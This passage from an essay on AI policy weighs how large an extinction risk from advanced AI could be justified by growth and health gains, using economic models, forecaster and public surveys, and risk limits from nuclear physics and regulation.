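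In 2003, Bostrom already gave different advice to people with a person-affecting view. If people alive today might live long enough to enjoy these technologies, they have to weigh the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe. He modelled the same trade-off in 2026.

The writer Matthew Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, replies that an AI able to kill everyone would presumably survive and build its own civilisation, which could settle the galaxies in our place. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement", unlike an asteroid strike that destroyed all intelligent life and so ended the whole future. Barnett therefore thinks we should count the loss as the deaths of the eight billion people alive today, and weigh it against the lives that AI could save.

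He would accept a one-year delay to cut the extinction probability by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one. Arithmetic supports both judgements if only living people count. About 62 million people die in a year and 620 million in a decade. Cutting the extinction probability by ten percentage points would prevent 800 million deaths on average, and cutting it by one would prevent 80 million. Barnett gives a higher estimate of nearly a billion deaths from a decade's delay. Even the lower figure is correct only if AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived.

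The replacement argument depends on the AI civilisation being worth about as much as a human one. Barnett thinks computers could be conscious and calls the contrary view confused. But if there is only an even chance that he is right, extinction would still destroy half the expected value of the future, which is an astronomically large loss. His other reply, which is harder to answer, is that anyone who wants to delay AI for the sake of the distant future has to show that the delay would change that future permanently, and not merely postpone a world run by AI. He doubts that anyone can predict such effects.

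### What a lower discount rate does to growth

Jones's formula for infinite consumption shows what happens as people give more weight to the future. If AI doesn't improve health,

break-even probability = 1/(1 + (γ − 1) × v) × r/(r + (γ − 1) × g₀).

Here *v* is the value of a year of life today, measured in years of consumption (6), *g*₀ is growth without AI (2%) and *r* is the effective discount rate. The second fraction approaches zero as *r* does. At γ = 2, lowering *r* from 2% to 0.55% reduces the break-even probability from 7.1% to 3.1%. The table extends this to lower rates and adds results for 10% growth.

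| Effective discount rate | γ = 2, infinite consumption | γ = 2, 10% growth | γ = 1, 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1% | 4.9% | 36% |
| 0.55% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 60% |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 75% |
| 0.01% | 0.07% | 0.06% | 80% |

The figures for γ = 2 fall because people would get rich without AI too. At 2% growth, their utility eventually comes close to its upper limit, so becoming infinitely rich overnight adds at most 50 times the gap between that limit and today's yearly utility. As the discount rate falls, this benefit stays roughly the same while the loss from extinction keeps growing.

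With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk rises instead, as Growiec and Prettner also found. But no economy can grow at 10% forever. If the worlds with and without AI eventually reached the same physical limit, AI would only get people there sooner, and the acceptable risk would also approach zero.

### Longer lives or more people

When AI also halves the death rate, a lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk instead, up to 91% in Jones's example.

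Most of this increase comes from having more people. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so when fewer people die, the population grows faster. Suppose births and deaths are both 1% a year without AI, so the population stays constant. With AI, deaths fall to 0.5% and the population grows by 0.5% a year indefinitely. After 1,000 years there are about 148 times as many people, and after 2,000 years about 22,000 times as many. On the total view all of them count, which is why the future with safe AI looked so much more valuable in that example.

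Jones recognised this concern. In his other example, where doubled lifespans justified a 50% extinction risk, the number of births each year stays fixed, so the population doubles rather than growing endlessly. If people instead had half as many children, the population would stay the same size, with just as many good years as before shared among fewer people. Jones's planner would then see no benefit in the longer lives and would accept no extinction risk for them.

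Many people would object that one life of 200 years is better than two lives of 100, perhaps because every death is bad in itself. The model leaves this out. It also doesn't apply to people who are already alive, who gain from a longer life whatever happens to the birth rate. If they don't discount their own future, doubling their life expectancy justifies a 50% risk.

All three results fall if ordinary medicine would eventually achieve the same gains. Ignoring growth, suppose it would achieve them 50 years later than AI.

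| Who counts, and what happens to the population | AI or never | AI now or the same medicine 50 years later |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, with a constant birth rate and low discounting | 91% | 22% |
| Everyone, with constant births, no discounting and humanity lasting 100,000 years | 50% | 0.025% |
| Only people alive now, with no discounting | 50% | 20% |

In the second row, AI makes the population larger for 50 years of a 100,000-year future, so it justifies a risk of only 1 in 4,000. In the first row, the justified risk stays at 22% because 50 extra years of faster population growth leave the world with about 28% more people forever. In practice, that increase is unlikely to last, since populations eventually run into limits or people choose how many children to have.

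Many people alive now would die before the medicine arrived, so medical gains can justify taking a large risk for their sake. These gains are a much weaker reason to take that risk for the sake of distant generations, who would probably have good medicine anyway.

### A world without advanced AI is dangerous too

These calculations assume that humanity would be safe from extinction without AI. Supporters of AI can reasonably reply that nuclear weapons and engineered diseases would still threaten humanity. If all dangers other than AI add up to a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and that chance never falls, humanity would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting 10,000.

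A supporter of the total view would then value AI mainly for its effect on that hazard rate. At 0.1% a year, humanity lasts 1,000 years on average. If safe AI halved the rate, the average would double to 2,000 years, which would justify a one-time extinction risk of up to 50%. A 90% cut would justify a risk of up to 90%. Lowering extinction risk from other causes extends humanity's life as better medicine extends a person's, and the ceiling on utility doesn't limit the value of doing so.

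*Longtermists should worry about AI not being developed*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the same concern to argue that a pause carries risk because it makes lasting stagnation more likely. But a pause can be temporary. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if AI is more dangerous than all other threats combined, and to raise it if AI is less dangerous.

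How long to wait also depends on the speed of safety research. Suppose AI would eliminate the 0.1% annual risk from other dangers but has a 20% chance of causing extinction itself, and researchers can cut that chance by a tenth each year. The first year of waiting would lower the risk from AI by two percentage points and add 0.1 points of risk from other dangers. Someone who cared only about humanity's long-run survival should wait about 29 years, until the risk from AI has fallen to around 1%. With the same rate of safety progress, Bostrom's model of living people recommended waiting eight months.

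### How faster growth could lower the total risk

*Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote "Situational Awareness", gives the fullest version of the reply. It distinguishes two kinds of danger. State risk comes from living with a technology. For example, each year with nuclear weapons brings another chance of war. Transition risk comes from developing new technology, such as through an experiment that could go disastrously wrong. Both kinds include the risk of extinction and of any equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

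State risk builds up with time. If *A* is the level of technology, the chance of surviving is e^(−X), where

X = ∫ (hazard rate at level *A* ÷ speed of progress at level *A*) dA.

If progress is twice as fast, people spend half as long at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% annual risk of catastrophe until it develops good enough defences. If that takes 200 years, the total risk is 18%. If it takes 100, the risk is 9.5%. If progress stops halfway, the annual risk continues forever and catastrophe is eventually certain.

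This argument works only if more advanced technology eventually makes the world safe. Otherwise *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain, although a permanent acceleration can sometimes make survival possible. To explain why safety might improve, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up some consumption to reduce the danger. Poor societies accept dangerous technology because they badly need what it produces. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less and survival matters more, so they spend more on safety. The hazard rate therefore rises and then falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution follows the same pattern as countries get richer.

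In this model, long-run survival requires that spending some of the extra output from better technology can make people safer without lowering their consumption, and that γ is above 1. At γ = 1 or below, people keep valuing extra consumption too much to spend enough on safety, so catastrophe is eventually certain. Logarithmic utility is the case γ = 1, so anyone who uses it to justify a large AI gamble can't also use this model to promise a safe future afterwards.

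In their main simulation, γ is 1.5 and the discount rate is 2%. The hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today, rises for roughly 25 years and then falls. Ignoring natural dangers, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving forever. If technology jumped ahead by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points.

We can also use these results to work out how much one-time risk from AI would be acceptable to someone who cared only about survival. An AI that delivered the ten-year jump would lower the total risk only if its own one-time risk was below about 1.1%. Even an AI that ended every other existential danger at once could justify a risk of no more than 35%, because humanity has a 65% chance of surviving without it. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% is far above the first limit but might be within the second.

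### When faster progress adds danger

The danger from AI may come mainly from developing it, in which case speed has a different effect. If each experiment in a series carries a fixed risk, running them faster brings the risk forward without changing the total. Trammell and Aschenbrenner interpret Jones's AI model this way. If the danger also depends on speed, the total can rise or fall. For example, if doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, people face four times the hazard for half as long, so the total doubles. If all the danger comes from new technology, stopping completely is safest.

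A good policy response can reverse the result even in the bad case. In their formula, if γ = 1.5 and halving consumption cuts the hazard rate by three-quarters, doubling the speed lowers the total risk by about a third, because the planner spends more on safety. But this assumes that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think that is reasonable for wastewater monitoring, which can detect a leak from any number of laboratories, but not for safety equipment that every laboratory needs.

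A later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), is more explicit about the limits of speed. It concludes that some growth rate minimises the total risk, and that this rate is typically positive and "may easily be high". Growing more slowly than that makes people poorer and less safe. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the paper adds that if the hazard rises disproportionately with the rate of experimentation, accelerating beyond a certain speed can increase the total risk.

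The model can therefore support slowing AI down. Suppose AI development at its present speed adds 1% a year to the hazard rate, close to Hubinger's estimate, while existing technologies add 0.1%. If doubling the speed quadruples the hazard from AI and leaves the hazard from existing technologies unchanged, the safest speed is about a third of the present one. Progress that would have taken ten years then takes 32, but the total risk incurred in making that progress falls from about 10% to 6%.

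Some commentators leave out these conditions. 2PM, a business publication, tells executives to express caution by steering rather than braking. *AI acceleration*, from Faster, Please!, ends with "Slowing AI progress may be the biggest risk of all." Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their work is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since tighter regulation is one of the main ways growth makes people safer in their model.

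They also analyse a balanced acceleration, which speeds up everything that affects the danger. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology speeds up, and the chance of survival drops from above zero to zero. Faster AI development could have the same effect if companies sped up work on capabilities without speeding up safety research as much. The policy results also assume that governments spend the right amount on safety, which Shulman and Thornley think they are far from doing.

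*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* applies a similar distinction to AI itself. A pause stops the danger from training stronger models, but models already in use still pose a danger every month.

### If the danger never ends

Tyler Cowen recommended the later version of the paper in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He has also argued that growth matters more if civilisation will end within a few centuries, because there is then no vast future to protect.

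Jones's utility function partly supports him. Suppose nobody discounts the future, but humanity will certainly end in 500 years. At γ = 2, raising growth from 2% to 10% would justify an extinction risk of up to about 1.1%. If humanity had a million years left, the same growth would justify a risk of less than 1 in 100,000, and if it had only 100 years, a risk of up to 4.8%. So at γ = 2 a shorter future strengthens the case for growth, but even an expected end within a few centuries justifies only a small risk. At γ = 1, a shorter future lowers the highest justified risk, from about 65% with 500 years left to 36% with 100, because the faster growth has less time to build up.

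The philosopher David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, shows more generally how lasting danger shrinks the value of the future. If every century is worth *v* and the risk of extinction is *r* per century forever, the expected value of the future is

v × (1 − r) ÷ r.

At a risk of 20% per century, which he uses as an example of a pessimistic estimate, the future is worth only four centuries, compared with 999 at a risk of 0.1%. A one-time AI gamble with a 10% chance of extinction would therefore shorten humanity's expected future by 40 years in the first case and almost 10,000 years in the second.

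Thorstad points out that in this model, removing all of this century's risk is never worth more than one extra century, because the next century is just as dangerous. Yet people who think the world is already very dangerous often treat that danger as a reason to put safety first. In a later paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), Thorstad argues that people overvalue efforts to reduce existential risk partly because they ignore the risks that remain. This is a serious objection to Bostrom's figure of ten million years. Even if the risk of extinction were only 0.1% per century, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving for a million years, so it would almost certainly never see most of a billion-year future.

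But lasting danger also shortens the time over which people can expect to benefit from growth. A risk of 20% per century works like a discount rate of about 0.22% a year. At γ = 2, that rate gives a break-even probability of about 1.1% for 10% growth, the same as if humanity were to end in 500 years. Pessimism about the future reduces the expected loss from extinction, but doesn't by itself justify taking a large risk with AI for economic gain.

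The future can still be enormously valuable if today's danger is temporary. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, following the astronomer Carl Sagan. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards. Cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would be worth 16 centuries. If the dangerous period lasted 20 centuries, the same cut would be worth less than half a century, because humanity would probably die out before reaching safety.

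Thorstad doubts that the danger will end soon. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, puts the total natural risk over the next century at only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is probably the best argument for a time of perils, but criticises an early version of Aschenbrenner's model for treating consumption as the source of danger when new technology is the greater worry. The later model answers this objection by making technology the source. It does not answer his other objection, that the world may never spend enough on safety because each country would rather let others pay for it.

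He leaves open whether AI itself could end the time of perils, perhaps by managing every other danger. If it could, and the risk would otherwise stay at 20% per century forever, his formula would justify a one-time extinction risk of up to 99.6%. If the risk would fall to 0.1% after two centuries anyway, the limit would be about 36%. These figures again compare AI now with no AI ever. At 20% per century, waiting 20 years would lower the chance of survival by only about four percentage points. Even someone who believed AI was humanity's only route to safety should therefore wait if that would reduce the chance that AI causes extinction by much more than four points.

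## How well the probability is known, and what risk is allowed elsewhere

A break-even extinction probability is useful only to someone who can tell whether the real probability is above or below it, and the argument's seventh premise is that people can. Mehra and Prescott had 90 years of American returns from which to estimate the equity premium, but advanced AI has no comparable record.

### Records kept by survivors

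Even the record for shares is biased upward. Stephen Brown, William Goetzmann and Stephen Ross showed in *Survival* (1995) that researchers who study only the markets that lasted will overestimate what investors could have expected. Shareholders in Russia lost everything after the 1917 revolution, but a long series of American returns doesn't include those losses.

Suppose 100 countries each have a share market. Every year each market has a 1% chance of being wiped out and otherwise returns 1.01%, so investors as a group earn nothing. After a century about 37 markets remain, each showing a gain of 1.01% a year. A historian who looked only at those would report a reward for risk that investors as a group never received. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Jorion and Goetzmann, 1999) found that American share prices rose by 4.3% a year after inflation between 1921 and 1996, the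 most of any country studied, while the median elsewhere was 0.8%.

No one survives an extinction to record it, so survivors will underestimate how often such disasters happen. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper of that name. Imagine 1,000 planets like Earth and a type of disaster that strikes half of them, killing everyone on nine in ten of those it strikes. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50 have had such a disaster. The survivors would estimate its frequency at about 9%, when it is really 50%.

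Teruji Thomas's philosophy paper *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) disputes that this biases our estimates. Survival is some evidence of safety, since people are more likely to be around if the risk is low, but this evidence takes a long time to add up. Over the four years since the release of ChatGPT, humanity would have had a 96% chance of surviving if the extinction risk were 1% a year and a 99.6% chance if it were 0.1%, so our survival barely favours the lower rate.

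### What surveys and forecasts have found

Without a record of such events, people estimate the probability by judgement. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 answered a question asking for the probability that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The survey asked about such outcomes in four different ways. Three of the medians were 5% and the other was 10%, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the result as robust on that basis.

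About 20,000 researchers received an invitation, and roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Wording a question four different ways doesn't address his objection if all four versions ask about the end of humanity.

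The answer also depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked people who had chosen to attend a Harvard event on the subject a nearly identical question, and their median was ten times the researchers'. Elsey and Moss surveyed American adults in 2023 for *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*. The most common answer was around 1%, but half the public would say more than 15%.

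Forecasters tend to give lower figures. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for specialists in various dangers and for "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports a median estimate for human extinction from any cause by 2100 of 6% among the specialists and 1% among the superforecasters. The table shows both groups' figures for AI alone, alongside those from the other surveys.

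| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no deadline | 5% |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| American adults, 2023 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 15% |
| 59 leading people in existential-risk work, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 | 25% |
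| Audience at a Harvard event | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | 40–60% |

The superforecasters' good record on other questions may not carry over to AI. In 2022 they gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025, so both groups were badly wrong, the superforecasters more so. When the institute later checked the near-term questions, it found no clear connection between people's accuracy and how much long-run danger they expected.

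The newest forecasts depend on how fast AI improves. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about the risk of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within a five-year period. The median expert put the probability of this happening by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if AI matches or surpasses the best people across mental and physical work by 2030. Optimists and pessimists alike reasoned that fast progress leaves governments and societies less time to adapt.

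In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' median for extinction by AI was about a quarter of their median for an AI catastrophe. If the same ratio applies to the catastrophe forecast for rapid progress, the probability of extinction is around 2.5%. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected similarly rapid progress to bring growth of 3.5% a year, which would justify an extinction risk of 2.1% at γ = 2 and 3.8% at γ = 1.5. On these forecasts, the gains and the risk roughly balance, before counting any health gains or losses to future generations. The ratio is crude, and a small change in it would tip the result either way.

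Some widely quoted figures concern disasters much smaller than extinction. *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI* reports that 272 experts saw a more than 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years from each of 18 kinds of AI risk. A financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

Kauk asked 241 language models the question that AI researchers had been asked. Their median answer was 10%, and their answers varied far less than people's. This adds little evidence because the models learned from what people have written about the risk, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

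### Whether the numbers mean anything

In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, the data journalist Shendruk (2026) calls an estimate of the probability of extinction by AI "a hunch with a percent sign". She thinks that combining many such estimates only produces another hunch. Rain forecasts rely on physics and long records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash come from a century of flights, but nothing comparable supports a probability of extinction by AI. She quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that forecasters have no special knowledge, evidence or models that would make their hunches more credible than anyone else's.

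Survey answers support her. In work connected with the 2022 tournament, the public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the question was phrased differently. Answers that can change by a factor of 750,000 are hardly estimates. Specialists probably hold firmer views, but nobody has shown that they can tell a 1% risk from a 2% one. Jones's planner with logarithmic utility accepts a large gamble at a hazard rate of 1% a year but refuses it at 2%.

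However, the objection counts against both sides. The argument for going ahead depends on the probability being below the break-even level, and nobody can say that it is if nobody can estimate it. Shendruk would prefer to discuss the harms AI is already doing. That may be a better use of a journalist's time, but a government deciding whether to license or forbid a dangerous system will act on some view of the risk, even if nobody states a number.

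### Averaging over disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a project in which 22 people discussed their disagreements about AI. The worried group, all specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

Treat both figures as extinction probabilities, and suppose a planner gives each group an even chance of being right. The probability to use in a one-time gamble is then

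0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.12% = 10.06%.

The result depends almost entirely on the worried group's estimate. It would drop only to 10% if the sceptics lowered their estimate to zero, but to about 5% if the worried group halved theirs. This is because, if the worried group is right, the chance that everyone dies is one in five, however confident the sceptics are.

A planner with Jones's break-even probability of 4.9% therefore has to be at least 76% sure that the sceptics are right before going ahead, or 90% sure if the break-even probability is 2.1%. Similarly, someone who trusted all 1,321 AI researchers equally should use their mean estimate of 16.2%, not the median of 5%. With γ = 1.5 and 10% growth, the break-even risk in Jones's formula is about 10%, so the gamble is acceptable if the planner uses the median but not the mean.

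Forecasters often combine estimates by taking the geometric mean of the odds instead, which gives only 1.7% here. This method is reasonable if both groups are making noisy measurements of the same quantity and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It seems a poor fit for this dispute, because one group may have the wrong picture of what AI will be like.

The better reply is to question the weights, because ordinary averaging gives a lot of influence to whoever gives the highest estimate. Yudkowsky's estimate is above 95%, so even a 6% weight on it adds at least 5.7 percentage points to the average, which is enough by itself to rule out the gamble at γ = 2. Sceptics can fairly ask what he has done to earn that weight. But to ignore him, they would need to be almost certain that he is wrong, which is a strong claim about a technology nobody has built yet.

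Low estimates of the risk matter more if the danger continues year after year. Suppose the annual risk of extinction is equally likely to be 0.01% or 2%. Humanity has a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years in the first case and practically none in the second, so its overall chance is 45%. Almost all of that chance comes from the case in which the sceptics are right that the risk is low. Someone who averaged the two annual risks first, to about 1%, would wrongly put the chance of survival at 0.004%.

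### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that uncertainty about a catastrophe can overwhelm everything else in a calculation. His "dismal theorem", from *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), concerns how much consumption people should give up today to be sure of one extra unit in the future:

β × E[(future consumption ÷ today's consumption)^(−γ)].

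At γ = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth 100 times as much to people who consume a tenth as much. If each tenfold deeper collapse is 1,000 times less likely than the one before, it adds a tenth as much to the average, and the total is finite. If each is only ten times less likely, it adds ten times as much, and the total is infinite.

Weitzman showed that limited data lead to an infinite total. People who have seen only a few outcomes can't rule out that the true range is much wider than what they have seen. Once they allow for that, the probability of more and more extreme outcomes falls too slowly for the total to be finite. Statisticians call this a fat tail.

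The theorem assumes that the tail stays fat however bad things get, that consumption can fall towards zero, and that the value of an extra unit rises without limit as consumption falls. Weitzman, who did not believe that people should give up everything they have, capped the loss with a figure resembling the value of a statistical life. He found that the answer then depended heavily on the cap.

The climate economist William Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that these conditions rarely hold. If consumption has a floor above zero, or the value of an extra unit stops rising as consumption falls, the result is no longer infinite. He also tested his own climate model with extreme inputs, and it produced a catastrophe only when the climate was very sensitive, damage was very high and governments failed to respond. This finding is less reassuring about AI, because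 warming takes decades and gives governments time to respond, while an AI might kill everyone before anyone noticed the danger.

Another objection is that the theorem applies equally to many other risks. Weitzman's list of other possible catastrophes included asteroids, pandemics and "runaway computer systems". If each carries an infinite expected loss, people should spend everything on preventing all of them, and the theorem gives no way to rank them. It also gives no basis for choosing whether to build AI, since an AI that might cause one catastrophe might also prevent another.

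Weitzman's theorem doesn't apply to the gamble in Jones's models, where extinction is a finite loss and its probability can't exceed 100% however little anyone knows about it. His argument still supports a more modest warning that when data are scarce, the result of a cost-benefit calculation may depend mostly on assumptions about outcomes nobody has observed.

### Limits on other dangers

Scientists have had to consider what extinction risk is acceptable before. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the atomic bomb, suggested that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction that would burn up the whole atmosphere. He and his colleagues calculated that such a fire would lose energy faster than it produced it. *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946), by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, set out the reasoning a year after the first test.

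Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, later insisted there had never been any chance. Compton's remark is nonetheless a rare case of a senior scientist naming a limit, and Jones's 4.9% is about 16,000 times that limit.

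Physicists faced a similar question around 2000, when a new collider at Brookhaven in New York was about to start. Some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that could convert the whole planet. One team argued that the probability was below 1 in 50 million, because the Moon and the stars have survived billions of years of bombardment by cosmic rays. In *A Critical Look at Risk Assessments for Global Catastrophes* (2004), the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out that this bound still allowed for an expected toll of 120 deaths; few laboratories would get permission for an experiment expected to kill that many people.

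Kent calculated that the risk would have to be no higher than about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year to be consistent with ordinary radiation safety, even if future generations were given no value. He also recommended agreeing on the limit before the experiment and involving experts with no stake in it. The physicists had a good answer about the collider itself because they also had theoretical reasons to think that dangerous strangelets could not form, but AI developers have no comparable theory.

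Nuclear regulators allow larger risks, but to fewer people. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats 1 in 10,000 a year as the highest risk of death that an industrial site should impose on any member of the public. Hubinger's estimate is about 100 times higher. British nuclear inspectors also have a target that the chance of an accident killing 100 or more people at a single site should be at most 1 in 100,000 a year, and ideally at most 1 in 10 million. If the tolerable risk falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the equivalent figures for eight billion deaths are about 1 in 8 trillion and 1 in 800 trillion a year, the second of which is close to Kent's figure.

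Safety calculations can also be wrong. American regulators aim for damage to a reactor's core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, and at least five cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years, even though the industry has detailed records of how pumps and valves fail. In 1954, American weapons scientists expected their Castle Bravo bomb to yield about six megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one of its ingredients. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argue in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that if an argument has even a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious mistake, its conclusion that a risk is one in a billion gives little reassurance.

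Supporters of the gamble can object that none of these activities could bring gains as large as those expected from AI. A collider produces knowledge and a reactor produces electricity that people could get some other way, so society has little reason to accept much risk from either. Cost-benefit reasoning does allow more risk for a larger gain.

But smaller gains don't explain the whole difference. Under Jones's rule, it takes a lasting rise in consumption of about 6% to justify a 1% risk of extinction. Compton's three in a million would take a rise of 0.0018%, or about a dollar a year for an average American. Almost any useful invention would raise consumption by more than that. Either Compton was far too cautious, or he cared about something that Jones's rule leaves out, such as the generations who would never be born. Regulators' limits also partly reflect politics and what engineers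 can achieve, so they don't prove what people would choose if they thought it through.

### How much risk the public would accept

*Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians. Half of them would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. In Bostrom's simplest model, 20 extra years alone would justify a 33% risk of extinction. Häggström guessed that an average person would refuse even a 1% risk for a far longer life, and the survey suggests he was right about roughly half of people.

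Four in five respondents would also support delaying advanced AI by ten years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%. If the catastrophe meant extinction, the delay would prevent 360 million deaths on average. About 620 million people die in a decade, so someone who expected AI to end all deaths and counted only living people would oppose the delay. Most respondents presumably don't expect AI to do that, or they care about more than the number of deaths.

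In the same survey, 94% wanted AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at 1 in 30 million per flight. Someone who takes ten flights a year for 50 years runs a total risk of about 1 in 60,000, far below any break-even probability in Jones's tables. But people say they want high safety standards partly because they give up nothing by saying so. The question about longer lives is better evidence because respondents would get something in return for the risk. Even then, an answer of "not even 1%" may express distrust more than a calculation, as only 23% of respondents trusted technology companies to make AI safe. If rephrasing a question can change people's estimates of the risk so much, it can probably also change how much risk they say they would accept.

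The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 American national security professionals between April and July 2026. It asked how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, meaning one that killed at least ten million people, and how much risk of one they would accept. Of those who answered both questions, 61% put the risk at or above the level they considered acceptable. 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of such a catastrophe by 2050. According to the institute's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the question about acceptable risk asked what they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI, rather than for economic growth. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, paid for the survey, but the respondents are unlikely to be especially averse to risk, since nearly half had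 worked for the Department of Defense.
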